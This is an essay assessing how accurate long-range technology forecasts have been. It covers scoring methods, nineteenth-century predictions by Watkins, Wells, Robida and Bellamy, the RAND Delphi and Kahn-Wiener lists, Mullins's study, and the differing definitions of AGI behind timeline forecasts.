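# How well long-range technology forecasts have come true, from the 1800s to the AGI timelines of the early 2020s

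## What does it mean for a technology forecast to come true?

Technology forecasting means predicting which machines and techniques will exist, what they will be able to do and how widely people will use them. Writers did this informally in the nineteenth century. From the 1960s, research institutes, space agencies and the United Nations did it in organised studies. In the early 2020s, surveys, online crowds and computer models produced dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most or all of the mental work people can do. Long-range forecasts look ten or more years ahead. Many have now reached their dates and can be scored, but the results depend a good deal on the scoring method.

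A technology forecast can be about capability, meaning what a technology will be able to do, or about adoption, meaning how widely people will use it, which people, and for what. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, compares one forecast of each kind. The capability forecast, "Flying cars will exist by 2010", came true because engineers had developed some by then, but the adoption forecast, "Flying cars will be commonplace by 2010", did not.

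The adoption forecast has not yet come true, as air taxis are still far from commonplace. According to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026), no electric air taxi had received a type certificate from the US aviation regulator by December 2026, and companies had moved their launch targets from 2023 to 2024 and then to 2025 and 2026. China is somewhat further along. *The flying taxi has been "five years away"* (Moran, 2026) describes operators selling sightseeing trips in pilotless two-seaters in two cities there.

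Even a forecast that a technology will exist needs a threshold for what counts as existing. *California Firm Starts Building First Customer-Bound Flying Cars* (Daleo, 2025) reported in December 2025 that Alef Aeronautics had begun building what the company believes will be the first true flying car to reach a customer, and that it expected the work to take several months. The flying car existed before 2010 if a prototype that has flown is enough, but not until 2026 at the earliest if a buyer must have one and we accept Alef's claim to be first.

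### Hits, confidence and baselines

The simplest measure of a set of forecasts is its hit rate, the share of judged forecasts marked correct. This excludes forecasts that nobody can check (Mullins could verify only 435 of 761). A hit rate also means little unless one knows how sure the forecaster was.

Suppose Ana and Ben each make twenty forecasts, and each gets ten right. Ana gave each of her forecasts a 50% chance, so she should have expected to get ten right. Ben gave each of his a 90% chance, so he should have expected to get eighteen right. If 90% had been the correct probability and the forecasts were independent, he would get ten or fewer right less than once in 100,000 tries. Someone who planned around Ana's forecasts would have kept a backup plan ready, while someone who planned around Ben's probably would not have.

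Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Ana is well calibrated and Ben is badly overconfident. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and Ana scores 0.25 to Ben's 0.41.

Good calibration can take little skill, though. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, points out that a person who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads will look impressively calibrated. Ana may have shown no more skill than that, since anyone who answers "50%" to every question scores exactly 0.25. A forecaster can also get a high hit rate with little skill by sticking to safe statements, such as that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years.

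A forecaster shows skill by beating a baseline, a simple rule such as "nothing changes" or "the trend continues" applied to the same questions. For some questions, the baseline can be random guessing. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who tested experts' political forecasts, asked whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same, so a random guess had a one in three chance of being right. Old technology forecasts rarely came with a fixed set of possible answers like that.

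### When the event comes early or late

Many technology forecasts give a year, but few events happen in exactly that year, so a judge has to decide how close is close enough. Mullins based the allowed error on the forecast's horizon, the time between when it was made and the date it gives. The event had to happen within 30% of the horizon on either side of that date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 has a ten-year horizon, so it succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003 and fails if it happens earlier or later. A forecast made in 2020 for 2060 would succeed if the event happened between 2048 and 2072. If a forecaster gave a range of years, Mullins used that range instead.

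Allowing larger errors for more distant dates seems fair, but it also makes longer forecasts more likely to succeed by luck. To estimate the effect of luck, Mullins imagined an event equally likely to occur in any of 59 years, the sum of the longest horizon in the data (36 years) and the largest timing error left after outliers were removed (23 years). The window for success, including the forecast year itself, is 1 + (2 × 0.3 × horizon) years wide. Dividing that width by 59 gives the chance of succeeding by luck.

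| Horizon | Tolerance | Width of window | Chance of a lucky hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3 years either way | 7 years | 12% |
| 20 years | 6 years either way | 13 years | 22% |
| 30 years | 9 years either way | 19 years | 32% |

So if ten-year and thirty-year forecasts have the same hit rate under this rule, the ten-year forecasts have beaten chance by more. Mullins averaged the chance of a lucky hit over every horizon from 1 to 36 years, got 21%, and used that as the baseline for the whole collection. This looks a little low, because the study included only forecasts of ten years or more, and averaging over horizons of 10 to 36 years gives about 25%.

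A hit rate also doesn't show the size or direction of the misses, so Mullins recorded two timing errors. The signed error is the actual year minus the forecast year. If someone predicted a technology for 1990 and it emerged in 1987, the signed error is −3 years and the absolute error, which ignores the sign, is 3 years. Over many forecasts, a negative average signed error means that events tended to come sooner than forecasters expected, and a positive one means that they tended to come later. The average absolute error gives the typical size of a miss. Both are needed because one forecast that is ten years too early and another that is ten years too late have an average signed error of zero.

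Neither error can be calculated for an event that never happened, because there is no actual year to compare with the forecast. The averages therefore leave out what may be the worst forecasts.

Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, raises a deeper objection to the scheme. In the notes to his essay on Open Philanthropy's site, he complains that Mullins read every forecast as a claim about when something would *first* happen, though many were not. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations in California, Spain and Australia would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so Mullins marked the forecast wrong, with an error of thirteen years. A 1978 forecast put the employment rate of working-age Canadian women in 1990 at 55.2%. The actual rate was 58.5%, so a planner who relied on the forecast would have been only about three percentage points out. But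 the rate had reached 55% in 1985, just outside the window, so Mullins marked this forecast wrong too. A forecast that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000 has no date of first occurrence. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, but thinks the collected forecasts could be useful to someone who scored them differently.

### Why old forecasts teach less than one would hope

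Muehlhauser looked at the record of long-range forecasting to learn whether it works. Most of the arguments he came across relied on anecdotes, with supporters listing a few old predictions that now look prescient and skeptics listing a few embarrassing ones. He found seven reasons why larger collections of forecasts mostly don't settle the question either.

Vague wording is the most familiar difficulty in judging whether a forecast came true. Some old forecasts are precise enough to check, like this one from 1972: "The CO2 concentration will reach 380 ppm by the year 2000." Others are less clear. A 1964 forecast said that a central store of data "with wide access" would be in use at some time between 1971 and 1991, and Muehlhauser asks what wide access means. The networks that grew into the internet began in the late 1960s, and the forecast comes true in different decades depending on whether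 wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. The wording leaves open whether to judge the forecast by capability or adoption. A judge who asks when ordinary people were using such a store will give a much later date than one who asks when it could be built.

Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to check, because suitable data may be missing. A forecaster in 1967 expected the United States to have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Mullins's team found two sources to check this against, but the sources disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

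The old forecasters hardly ever expressed their confidence in numbers, so Mullins inferred it from their wording. Mullins took "will", "should", "likely" and "probably" to mean a chance above 60%, and treated those statements as definite predictions that the event would happen. Mullins took "may", "could" and "perhaps" to mean a chance of 40 to 60%, and excluded those statements. This makes scoring possible, but a forecaster who was 65% sure gets the same mark as one who was 99% sure, and nobody can recover their calibration afterwards.

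Baselines are usually missing too, and Muehlhauser did not find Mullins's random-guess model convincing. It is also unclear how hard the forecasters were trying. Few had reason to expect anyone to check their forecasts later, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies ever did.

Muehlhauser's last two reasons concern what we can infer from a score. If forecasts from trend lines beat forecasts from expert panels, the method may be better, or the people using it may have picked easier subjects. It is hard to tell which without an experiment that assigns methods at random. Past forecasters also worked on different questions and had different training from the people who now want to learn from them, so their results may not apply to them. He had his own organisation's grant decisions in mind, but the same doubt applies to using the record of a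 1964 RAND panel to judge a 2022 survey of AI researchers.

A careful judge can set aside the vague forecasts and build at least a rough baseline for many of the others. But the judge can't recover the missing probabilities, so the older record consists largely of hit rates, with very little information about calibration.

### What a date for AGI is a date for

The problem of wording is worse for AGI, because forecasters use the same term with different meanings. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work", while Google DeepMind's definition refers to "most cognitive tasks". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires AGI to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and distinguishes it from "Replacement AI", which would also have to do physical work. It also mentions reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered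 a threshold of an AI that can generate $100 billion. A forecast based on that threshold is close to an adoption forecast, since the obvious way to show that a system can earn such a sum is for customers to pay it.

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from such differences in definition. The same is true of disagreement about whether it already has. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. Someone who had predicted "AGI by 2026" without defining it could now claim to have been right, and a critic could say the forecast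 was wrong, even if they agreed about what the model can do.

The surveys by the research group AI Impacts are more careful, and much of the evidence on expert opinion comes from them. They use two definitions, both from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are asked to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Both standards are very high. An older survey definition, also called HLMI, required only systems that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", so two forecast dates for HLMI may refer to different things.

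For both definitions, the survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption." *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which was stricter still in its questions about single tasks. In those questions, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to, and respondents were to ignore whether it would. So these dates, like most dates for AGI, are forecasts of capability. A survey date for HLMI is the year by which machines could do all the work, and employers might take decades longer to hand it over, or never do so.

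The question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) asks respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so a war or a collapse in research would void the forecast rather than refute it. The headline date is usually the year by which the combined answers give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving. Because HLMI will arrive at most once, its arrival ten years before or after that date would not by itself show that the 50% was wrong.

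Respondents also may not have followed AI Impacts' instructions. In each survey they put FAOL more than sixty years later than HLMI, which is strange, because machines that can do every task should be able to do nearly every occupation, if not all. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but they suggest that respondents may have read the question about occupations as one about adoption, despite the instruction, and given the year when machines would actually have taken over the jobs.

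## What did writers of the 1800s foresee about the twentieth century?

Most nineteenth-century writing about the twentieth century was fiction. When the English novelist H. G. Wells looked for serious forecasts, he found only a handful, compared with more than a hundred books and pamphlets of stories. Wells (1902) argued in *Anticipations*, first published in 1901, that fiction is poorly suited to forecasting because a novelist has to show one definite future, and because many novelists mainly wanted to mock or moralize about the present.

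An invention in a novel counts as a forecast only if the author meant it as one. The French cartoonist Albert Robida was joking much of the time in *Le Vingtième Siècle* (1883). The American novelist Edward Bellamy wrote in a postscript to *Looking Backward* (1888) that he meant the book in all seriousness as a forecast. The essays that prominent Americans wrote for newspapers before the Chicago exposition of 1893 range from solemn to facetious. The best source for a long list of plainly sincere predictions is a magazine article from the last month of the century.

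### Watkins's 28 predictions for the year 2000

Watkins (1900) wrote in *What May Happen in the Next Hundred Years*, an article in the *Ladies' Home Journal*, that he had asked the "wisest and most careful men" in American science and learning to each forecast his own field up to the start of 2001. He did not name them. Open Culture's *In 1900, Ladies' Home Journal Publishes 28 Predictions for the Year 2000* (2013) counts 28 predictions, while Rose (2007), in *The next (last) 100 Years*, counts 29. The full text, reprinted in Playing in the World Game's *Predictions from 1900*, has 28 paragraphs, most of which contain several claims.

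Each rating in the table applies to a whole paragraph, compared with the United States at the end of 2000. "Unclear" means important parts of the paragraph had different outcomes. "Social custom" covers population, health, schooling, spelling and law.

| Kind of forecast | Right | Wrong | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (15) | 6: photographs sent by wire; trains at 150 mph; bomber fleets and "forts on wheels"; live pictures from abroad; worldwide wireless telephones; opera sent to homes | 6: ships to England in two days; strawberries as large as apples; peas as large as beets; flowers of any colour; no mosquitoes or flies; no wild animals | 3: vegetables grown by electricity; oranges in Philadelphia; few drugs swallowed |
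| Adoption (7) | 2: hot and cold air on tap; automobiles in place of horses | 4: no street cars; bought meals in place of home cooking; air-ships unable to compete for passengers or freight; shopping by pneumatic tube | 1: no coal for heating or cooking |
| Social custom (6) | 0 | 4: 350 to 500 million Americans; no C, X or Q; everybody able to walk ten miles; free university for all | 2: taller Americans living in suburbs; no food exposed in shops |
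| All 28 | 8 | 14 | 6 |

Leaving out the six unclear paragraphs, Watkins got 8 of 22 right, a hit rate of 36%.

Three of those eight predictions count as hits only on a generous reading. Amtrak's Acela train reached 150 miles an hour when it entered service in December 2000, but only on short stretches, and Watkins also expected trains to run from New York to San Francisco in a day and a night. Americans could heat or cool a house by turning a dial, but the air did not come from the central plant he had predicted. Automobiles replaced horses, but his heading claimed that they would become cheaper than horses were in 1900, and new ones never did.

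Three of the misses are harsh judgments. Most American cities had scrapped their street cars by 2000, but fast traffic stayed on the streets instead of moving into tunnels and onto trestles, as Watkins had expected. Plenty of people bought cooked meals, but buying one's own food had not become "an extravagance". The forecast about air-ships would be right if he meant only dirigibles. Counting the three generous hits as misses would lower Watkins's score to 5 of 22, while counting the three harsh misses as hits would raise it to 11.

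Most of Watkins's predictions that are hard to mark right or wrong were half right. By 2000, American homes had almost stopped burning coal, but power stations burned it to make about half of the country's electricity, which he had expected to come from rivers and tides. Ships and aircraft brought summer fruit from the southern hemisphere in winter, but nobody was growing oranges in the suburbs of Philadelphia. Doctors could photograph a beating heart inside the chest, but patients still swallowed most of their medicines. Farmers used electric light in greenhouses, but they did not grow crops by running currents through the soil. Shops refrigerated and wrapped much of their food, but grocers were not arrested for leaving fruit uncovered. Americans had grown taller and about half of them lived in suburbs, but the city house had not disappeared, and they lived to 77 on average instead of the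 50 he predicted.

Watkins got 6 of 12 predictions right on capability, 2 of 6 on adoption and none of 4 on social custom. We would expect this order if writers predict machines better than they predict people, but the numbers are very small and depend on how the predictions are sorted. For example, the paragraph on mosquitoes could count as adoption, because Watkins expected boards of health to drain pools and treat streams, and they already knew how to do both.

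Of the twelve capability forecasts that can be judged, five concern living things (strawberries, peas, flowers, insects and wild animals), and Watkins got all five wrong. He got six of the other seven right. Several of those extended a device that already worked. He noted that photographs were being sent by telegraph over short distances and that people talked by telephone from New York to Brooklyn. With plants, he extended a trend instead. A century earlier the pansy had been half an inch across, and it had grown since, so he supposed that it would reach the size of a sunflower.

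Even his best technical forecasts assume households like those of 1900. He illustrates the wireless telephone with a husband in mid-Atlantic talking to his wife, who is "sitting in her boudoir in Chicago".

### The 1893 essays, Robida and Bellamy

The same assumptions appear in the essays written for the Chicago fair. According to American Heritage, a press syndicate sent a questionnaire about life in the 1990s to 74 writers, officials, business leaders and clergymen, and weekly newspapers ran the answers before the fair opened. The first instalment, the American Press Association's *A Century of Growth*, prints the questions, which cover money, divorce, dress, the railroads and the "political and social status of woman". One is about the future of the "servant problem", the difficulty of finding and keeping household staff, so the organisers assumed that homes in 1993 would still have servants.

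The poet Ella Wheeler Wilcox predicted that the government would set up colleges for servants, who would be better paid, "more plentiful" and more respectful. By 1993 most middle-class households had no servants. Wilcox did better on technology, predicting that airships would make travel easier, though she also expected pneumatic tubes to carry freight. Her forecast that women would become financially independent of men was a good one. She thought this would reduce crime, because wives who no longer needed to rifle their husbands' pockets would not give birth to kleptomaniacs.

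The other five contributors to that instalment also had mixed success. The preacher T. De Witt Talmage wrote that tuberculosis and cancer would be as easy to cure as influenza, which proved roughly right for most tuberculosis but wrong for cancer. He also expected people to commonly live to 150. W. R. Grace, a former mayor of New York, correctly expected American factories to compete with Europe's in most goods, and thought there might be a railway from New York to Buenos Aires. The labour leader Terence Powderly predicted that the government would own the railways, telegraphs and telephones, that nobody would be very rich or very poor, and that unions would vanish because workers would no longer need them. The theatre manager A. M. Palmer discussed only drama. The editor J. W. Sullivan declined to make a forecast, and recalled that the French revolutionary Babeuf had predicted the end of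 rank and poverty by 1892.

Robida's novel describes a technology in much more detail than any of these. Willems (1999), in *A Stereoscopic Vision of the Future*, translates Robida's account of the *téléphonoscope*, a crystal sheet on the wall of a home in 1952. The viewer picks a theatre, makes the connection, and watches and hears the play as if from the front row. The device also delivers news and lets people shop. It is recognisably television, although Robida had some help from his own time. *Le Vingtième Siècle d'Albert Robida* sets the téléphonoscope beside proposals and hoaxes from 1878 to 1881 about seeing at a distance.

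In Robida's novel, women can vote and enter every profession. The heroine, Hélène Colobry, tries law, politics, journalism and finance. Most lawyers are women, and men handle the dull cases because women are better at moving juries to tears. Robida was right about the direction of change but wrong about its pace and cause. Until 1965, a French husband could legally object to his wife taking a job.

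It is hard to say how much of this Robida believed. He treated the emancipation of women as comedy, with a duel that ends when a spectator drops an umbrella from a flying cab. *Albert Robida's Twentieth Century* (Angenot, 1983) describes him as a conservative satirist, but also as the one writer of his century whose picture of the next was "never fundamentally wrong". That seems too generous, since in Robida's book hoses carry meals to every flat and France has a robot for president. Because he wrote satire, readers can credit him with foresight for the screen and dismiss the robot as a joke, which makes it hard to count any of his forecasts as wrong.

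Bellamy wanted his predictions to be taken seriously, so they deserve a stricter reading. In *Looking Backward*, a man falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in the Boston of 2000, where concert halls send live music into homes by telephone at all hours. Radio did this within forty years of the book. But Bellamy's main forecast was social. In his version of 2000, the nation owns all industry, and men and women serve in an "industrial army" until they retire at 45. *Edward Bellamy Looks Backward to the 1893 World's Fair* (2024) describes how he used the novel's success to found a newspaper that campaigned for nationalised industry. He hoped to bring about the society he predicted, but the United States of 2000 had nothing like it.

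One hit and one failed assumption from each writer prove little, since almost any long book about the future would contain both. Wise (1976) offers better evidence in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*. He compared Americans' predictions from those fifty years with what happened, and found that forecasts of the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific subject was unrelated. So if Watkins did consult the best men in each field, it may not have improved his article much.

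### How Wells got from motor cars to suburbs

Wells's *Anticipations* shows that a writer of the time could foresee some social effects. Wells wrote that motor trucks, private cars and motor omnibuses were "quite obviously coming", and that companies would build separate roads for them because horse traffic would slow them down. These roads would be wide, with the two directions of traffic kept apart and bridges in place of level crossings. The surface might be very good asphalt, though he thought some entirely new material more likely. Apart from the new material, this is a fair description of a motorway, but he expected such roads too early. He imagined an Englishman of 1910 reading that America and Germany already had thousands of miles of them.

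From there he worked out what faster travel would do to cities. He assumed that people will spend at most about an hour getting to work and an hour getting home. The radius of a city in miles is then roughly the speed of travel in miles an hour, and its area grows with the square of the speed:

| Way of travelling | Radius | Area |
|---|---|---|
| On foot | 4 miles | about 50 square miles |
| By horse | 8 miles | about 200 square miles |
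| By a cheap suburban service at 30 mph | 30 miles | about 2,800 square miles |

Wells thought 30 miles an hour a very moderate estimate of future travel speeds. He wrote that with faster transport, a Londoner of 2000 might live almost anywhere in England and Wales south of Nottingham and east of Exeter, and that people from New York and Philadelphia would be able to live anywhere between Washington and Albany.

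Wells also asked whether people would want to live further out. He expected families to move outwards for gardens, country air and a house of their own. Shops, schools and doctors kept them near the centre, but better deliveries and telephones would make it less important to live near shops, and schools and doctors could gather in smaller towns. People would still love crowds and theatres, so the old centre would stay busy as a place to shop and meet. He concluded that the great cities would spread into loose "urban regions".

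Wells at first assumed that London's population, which had multiplied by seven in a century, would do so again, and he pictured gigantic tenements over roofed streets. He dropped that expectation when he stopped extending the growth curve and looked at what had caused the crowding.

H. G. Wells was right that cities would spread outward, as the American suburbs of 2000 show, but his population figures were too high. He expected London, Berlin and St Petersburg to pass twenty million people each and New York to reach forty million. Greater New York had about nineteen million a century later. In a footnote, he wrote that he did not think it at all probable that aircraft would ever seriously change transport.

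His social foresight was also patchy. He pictured a suburban "mistress of the house" ordering the shopping by telephone, and counted her wish for a household of her own among the forces moving families outwards. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* says he seems not to have imagined women taking jobs almost as often as men do. The article summarises a 2007 assessment by Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, who judged about 80% of the book's dozens of predictions at least partly right and 60% "extremely accurate".

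Those percentages are far higher than Watkins's 36%, but "at least partly right" is an easy standard. By that standard, Watkins's six unclear paragraphs would count as successes, giving him 14 of 28. Wells probably still comes out ahead, though a different judge might find a smaller gap.

### Did forecasters around 1900 do better than those of the 1960s?

A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record*, an online discussion of old predictions, claims that the forecasters of Wells's day did much better than their successors. The commenter summarises Paul Milo's book *Your Flying Car Awaits* (2009) as finding that most predictions fail, and that those from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries were "vastly more correct" than those from 1950 to 1970. The commenter gives no figures.

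Milo's book can't show which period's forecasts came true more often, because it is mainly a collection of failures. Its subtitle refers to "dead-wrong predictions of the twentieth century", and Antick Musings' *Your Flying Car Awaits by Paul Milo* (2025) describes it as mostly about mid-century ideas that didn't happen. A reader on LibraryThing's *Your Flying Car Awaits* adds that only the last chapter covers accurate predictions and that the book has no notes or bibliography. In New Jersey Monthly's *Why We're Not the Jetsons*, Milo made the milder claim that the forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s were "more optimistic". That may well be true, but it concerns the direction of their mistakes and doesn't show whether they made more of them.

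Broader collections of predictions show no such gap. Wise found that less than half of the predictions from 1890 to 1940 had come true or were on the way to doing so. For the later period, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports on a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. A panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely.

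The two results are not strictly comparable. Wise gave credit for predictions that were still coming true, while the panel required them to come true on time, so the older forecasts were judged more leniently. The older forecasts also came from many people over fifty years, and unusually accurate ones from around 1900 could be hidden among worse ones from the 1930s. Watkins's score doesn't suggest that forecasts from around 1900 were unusually accurate. Wells's does, but he is only one author, and people still read him partly because he was so often right.

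### Which forecasts people remember

Watkins was one of many people making predictions at the time. ABC News' *1900 Predictions of the 20th Century* (2000) describes how American newspapers filled with predictions in the last week of 1900, including scientists' hopes of talking with Martians. The Saturday Evening Post (2011) says that most such predictions "are promptly forgotten" but that Watkins "deserves to be remembered". Another article about him is titled *Ten 100-year predictions that came true*.

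Scoring all 28 of Watkins's paragraphs prevents anyone from picking out the best ten, but some selection bias remains. His article probably became famous because it predicted television and wireless telephones. If so, a typical article from December 1900 would score below 36%.

An author's fame can also preserve a forecast. Jules Verne's publisher rejected his novel about the Paris of 1960. When it appeared in 1994, it attracted wide attention, which Willems attributes more to Verne's name than to the book. Robida was very popular in his day, but according to Angenot, only one of his books was readily available by 1983, in a recent reprint.

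Selection also favours bad predictions, because they are funny. The 1893 essays are now best known from *Today Then*, a collection published by the Montana historian Dave Walter, and reviewers enjoyed the mistakes. APS's *Today Then* (1995), a review in an American Physical Society newsletter, remarked, "How wrong they were!" The Los Angeles Times' *Today Then* (1993) quoted a former postmaster general who was sure that the price of a stamp would fall from two cents to one, when in 1993 it was 29 cents. Mental Floss' *21 Predictions for 1993 from 1893* includes a prediction of a three-hour working day. Lists like these favour absurd and uncanny predictions, and leave out the ordinary ones that were a bit too high or a few years late.

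Forecasts that little would change seem to have disappeared almost completely. In Smithsonian magazine's *I Have Seen the Retrofuture*, a collector whose archive of past visions of the future goes back to Bellamy writes that the status quo is the one vision he has never come across. But people did make such forecasts, and Wise had enough of them to compare with forecasts of change, finding no significant difference in accuracy.

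## How often were organised long-range forecasts right?

In the 1960s, research institutes began to publish long lists of dated forecasts. These lists are better evidence than the famous predictions of 1900 because a judge can score every item, including the forgotten ones. Judges have done this for several collections, with results ranging from 10% to 89% right, though much of that range comes from how the forecasts were scored.

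### The Delphi method

Several of the lists came from the Delphi method, developed after the Second World War by researchers at RAND, a think tank founded to advise the US Air Force. The organisers send a questionnaire to a panel of experts, then send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and invite them to reconsider. After a few rounds, they take the median answer as the group's forecast. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) explains that experts who meet in person may defer to a dominant colleague or go along with the majority. Anonymity reduces that risk, but the push for consensus can still suppress a useful minority view.

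In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method to forecast up to fifty years ahead. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons, and sent each panel four questionnaires about two months apart. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of those 82, 42 worked for RAND or advised it.

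The science panel began by listing inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the answers to 49 items. In the second round, each expert spread probabilities over a series of time periods, which gave the year by which that expert thought an item had a 50% chance of happening. In later rounds, the experts saw how far they agreed, and those with unusual opinions gave reasons, which the organisers passed on to the rest. Two items developed like this (the brackets hold the middle half of the answers):

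| Item | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control of some hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Widespread use of drugs that change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The date for the drugs moved by 67 years in two rounds. Gordon and Helmer could not tell how much of this came from panelists changing their minds, because they had sharpened the wording and the panel's membership had changed. Yokoo and Koshiba found in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that repeating the questions in a Japanese survey made opinions converge, especially about dates, but this doesn't show that the later dates were more accurate.

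The RAND panels expected that by 1984 organ transplants would be common, libraries would look up documents automatically and satellites would relay communications worldwide. All three forecasts were roughly right. The panels also wrongly expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984, and fusion power and astronauts on Mars by 2000.

The panel expected a world population of 5.1 billion in 2000, but the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the experts' whole range lay below the curve projected from past growth. At 2% a year, roughly the rate of the early 1960s, the population would have reached about 6.5 billion, so extending the trend would have been more accurate than the panel's forecast.

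### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute, another American think tank, listed a hundred "very likely" innovations in *The Year 2000* (1967). Richard Albright organised the panel that graded them for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*. Muehlhauser (2016) describes the procedure in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. Eight experts from industry and universities independently graded each forecast "Bingo" (1), "Okay" (2), "Not Yet" (3), "Oops" (4) or "What?" (5), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower. This rule is demanding, because a forecast with seven grades of "Okay" and one of "Not Yet" would average 2.125 and fail.

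About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best-rated ones included cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The judges disagreed most about vague items, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They said they would endorse "about 90-95 per cent" of the list, which he takes to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to come true. The phrase alone could mean less, since someone can consider every innovation on a list very likely and still expect some to fail. But Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range is odds of five to one, a probability of 83%. If they thought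 everything on the first list was likelier than everything on the second, they gave each of the hundred a chance above 83%.

This depends heavily on a loose phrase. Kahn and Wiener also denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, although Muehlhauser thinks they meant the book's broad scenarios and not this list. He allows that a "great likelihood" might have meant as little as 65%, in which case they should have got around 60 right. A more lenient panel might have counted around 60 as right instead of 45, but probably not 90. So Kahn and Wiener were very likely overconfident, though it is hard to say by how much. It is even harder to say whether they showed any skill, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same hundred items.

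### Mullins's 435 forecasts

*The Year 2000* is also one of the 16 documents in Mullins's study, along with Gordon and Helmer's report and forecasts from NASA, the United Nations, the Club of Rome and others. By Mullins's 30% rule for timing, 152 of the 435 verified forecasts (35%) were right.

| Group | Forecasts | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| **By method** | | |
| Several methods combined | 7 | 100% |
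| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert judgement | 61 | 16% |
| Analysis of other sources | 8 | 13% |
| **By domain** | | |
| Demographics | 135 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 30% |
| Economy | 91 | 18% |
| **By horizon** | | |
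| 10 years | 47 | 34% |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 33% |
| More than 20 years | 260 | 36% |

Mullins concludes that forecasts from trends are more accurate than forecasts from experts. But the table of methods lists only one source document for all 61 expert forecasts, and the breakdown by document suggests that 60 came from Gordon and Helmer and one from a US intelligence report. The 16% for experts is therefore essentially the score of a single 1964 exercise. Its science panel had to look for breakthroughs, and nobody knows how well trend lines would have done on the same subjects. The 48% for quantitative trends also depends heavily on one document, NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which supplied 28 of the 80 forecasts and half of the hits. Without it, the rate falls to about 37%, roughly the same as for models.

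Mullins also states that every method beat an uninformed guess, but the statistical test does not show this. The test was for methods that did significantly worse than the 21% expected from luck, and it found none. After Mullins removed outliers, expert judgement scored 17%, which is below the level expected from luck. In an appendix that counts nine expert hits out of 61, the same test gives a p-value of 0.04, which by the usual standard would make the experts significantly worse than chance.

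The marking of the RAND forecasts is also open to question. One forecast was that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, and Mullins judged that this had arrived in 1942 with the bazooka. But Gordon and Helmer's list specifies "silent plastic match-lit projectiles", which the bazooka did not fire. The forecast probably fails either way, but the reason would be that armies never adopted the weapon, rather than that it arrived 42 years before the forecast date.

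Economic forecasts did worse than those in any other domain, but more than half of them came from gaming and scenarios, one of the weaker methods. It is also hard here to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the method.

Hit rates were nearly the same at all horizons, but under the 30% rule lucky hits are much more common at long horizons. The ten-year forecasts did far better than the 12% expected from luck, while those beyond twenty years may have done little better than luck.

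### Predicting whether and predicting when

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013), an earlier study that Mullins co-wrote, found instead that forecasts with shorter horizons were significantly more accurate. It covered about 300 technology forecasts and used the same 30% rule. The hit rate was 38 to 39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. By contrast, the technology forecasts in Mullins's study, all with horizons of ten years or more, had a hit rate of 37%. The samples differ, and the earlier one left out horizons beyond twenty years as outliers. Together, the two studies don't settle how fast accuracy falls as horizons lengthen.

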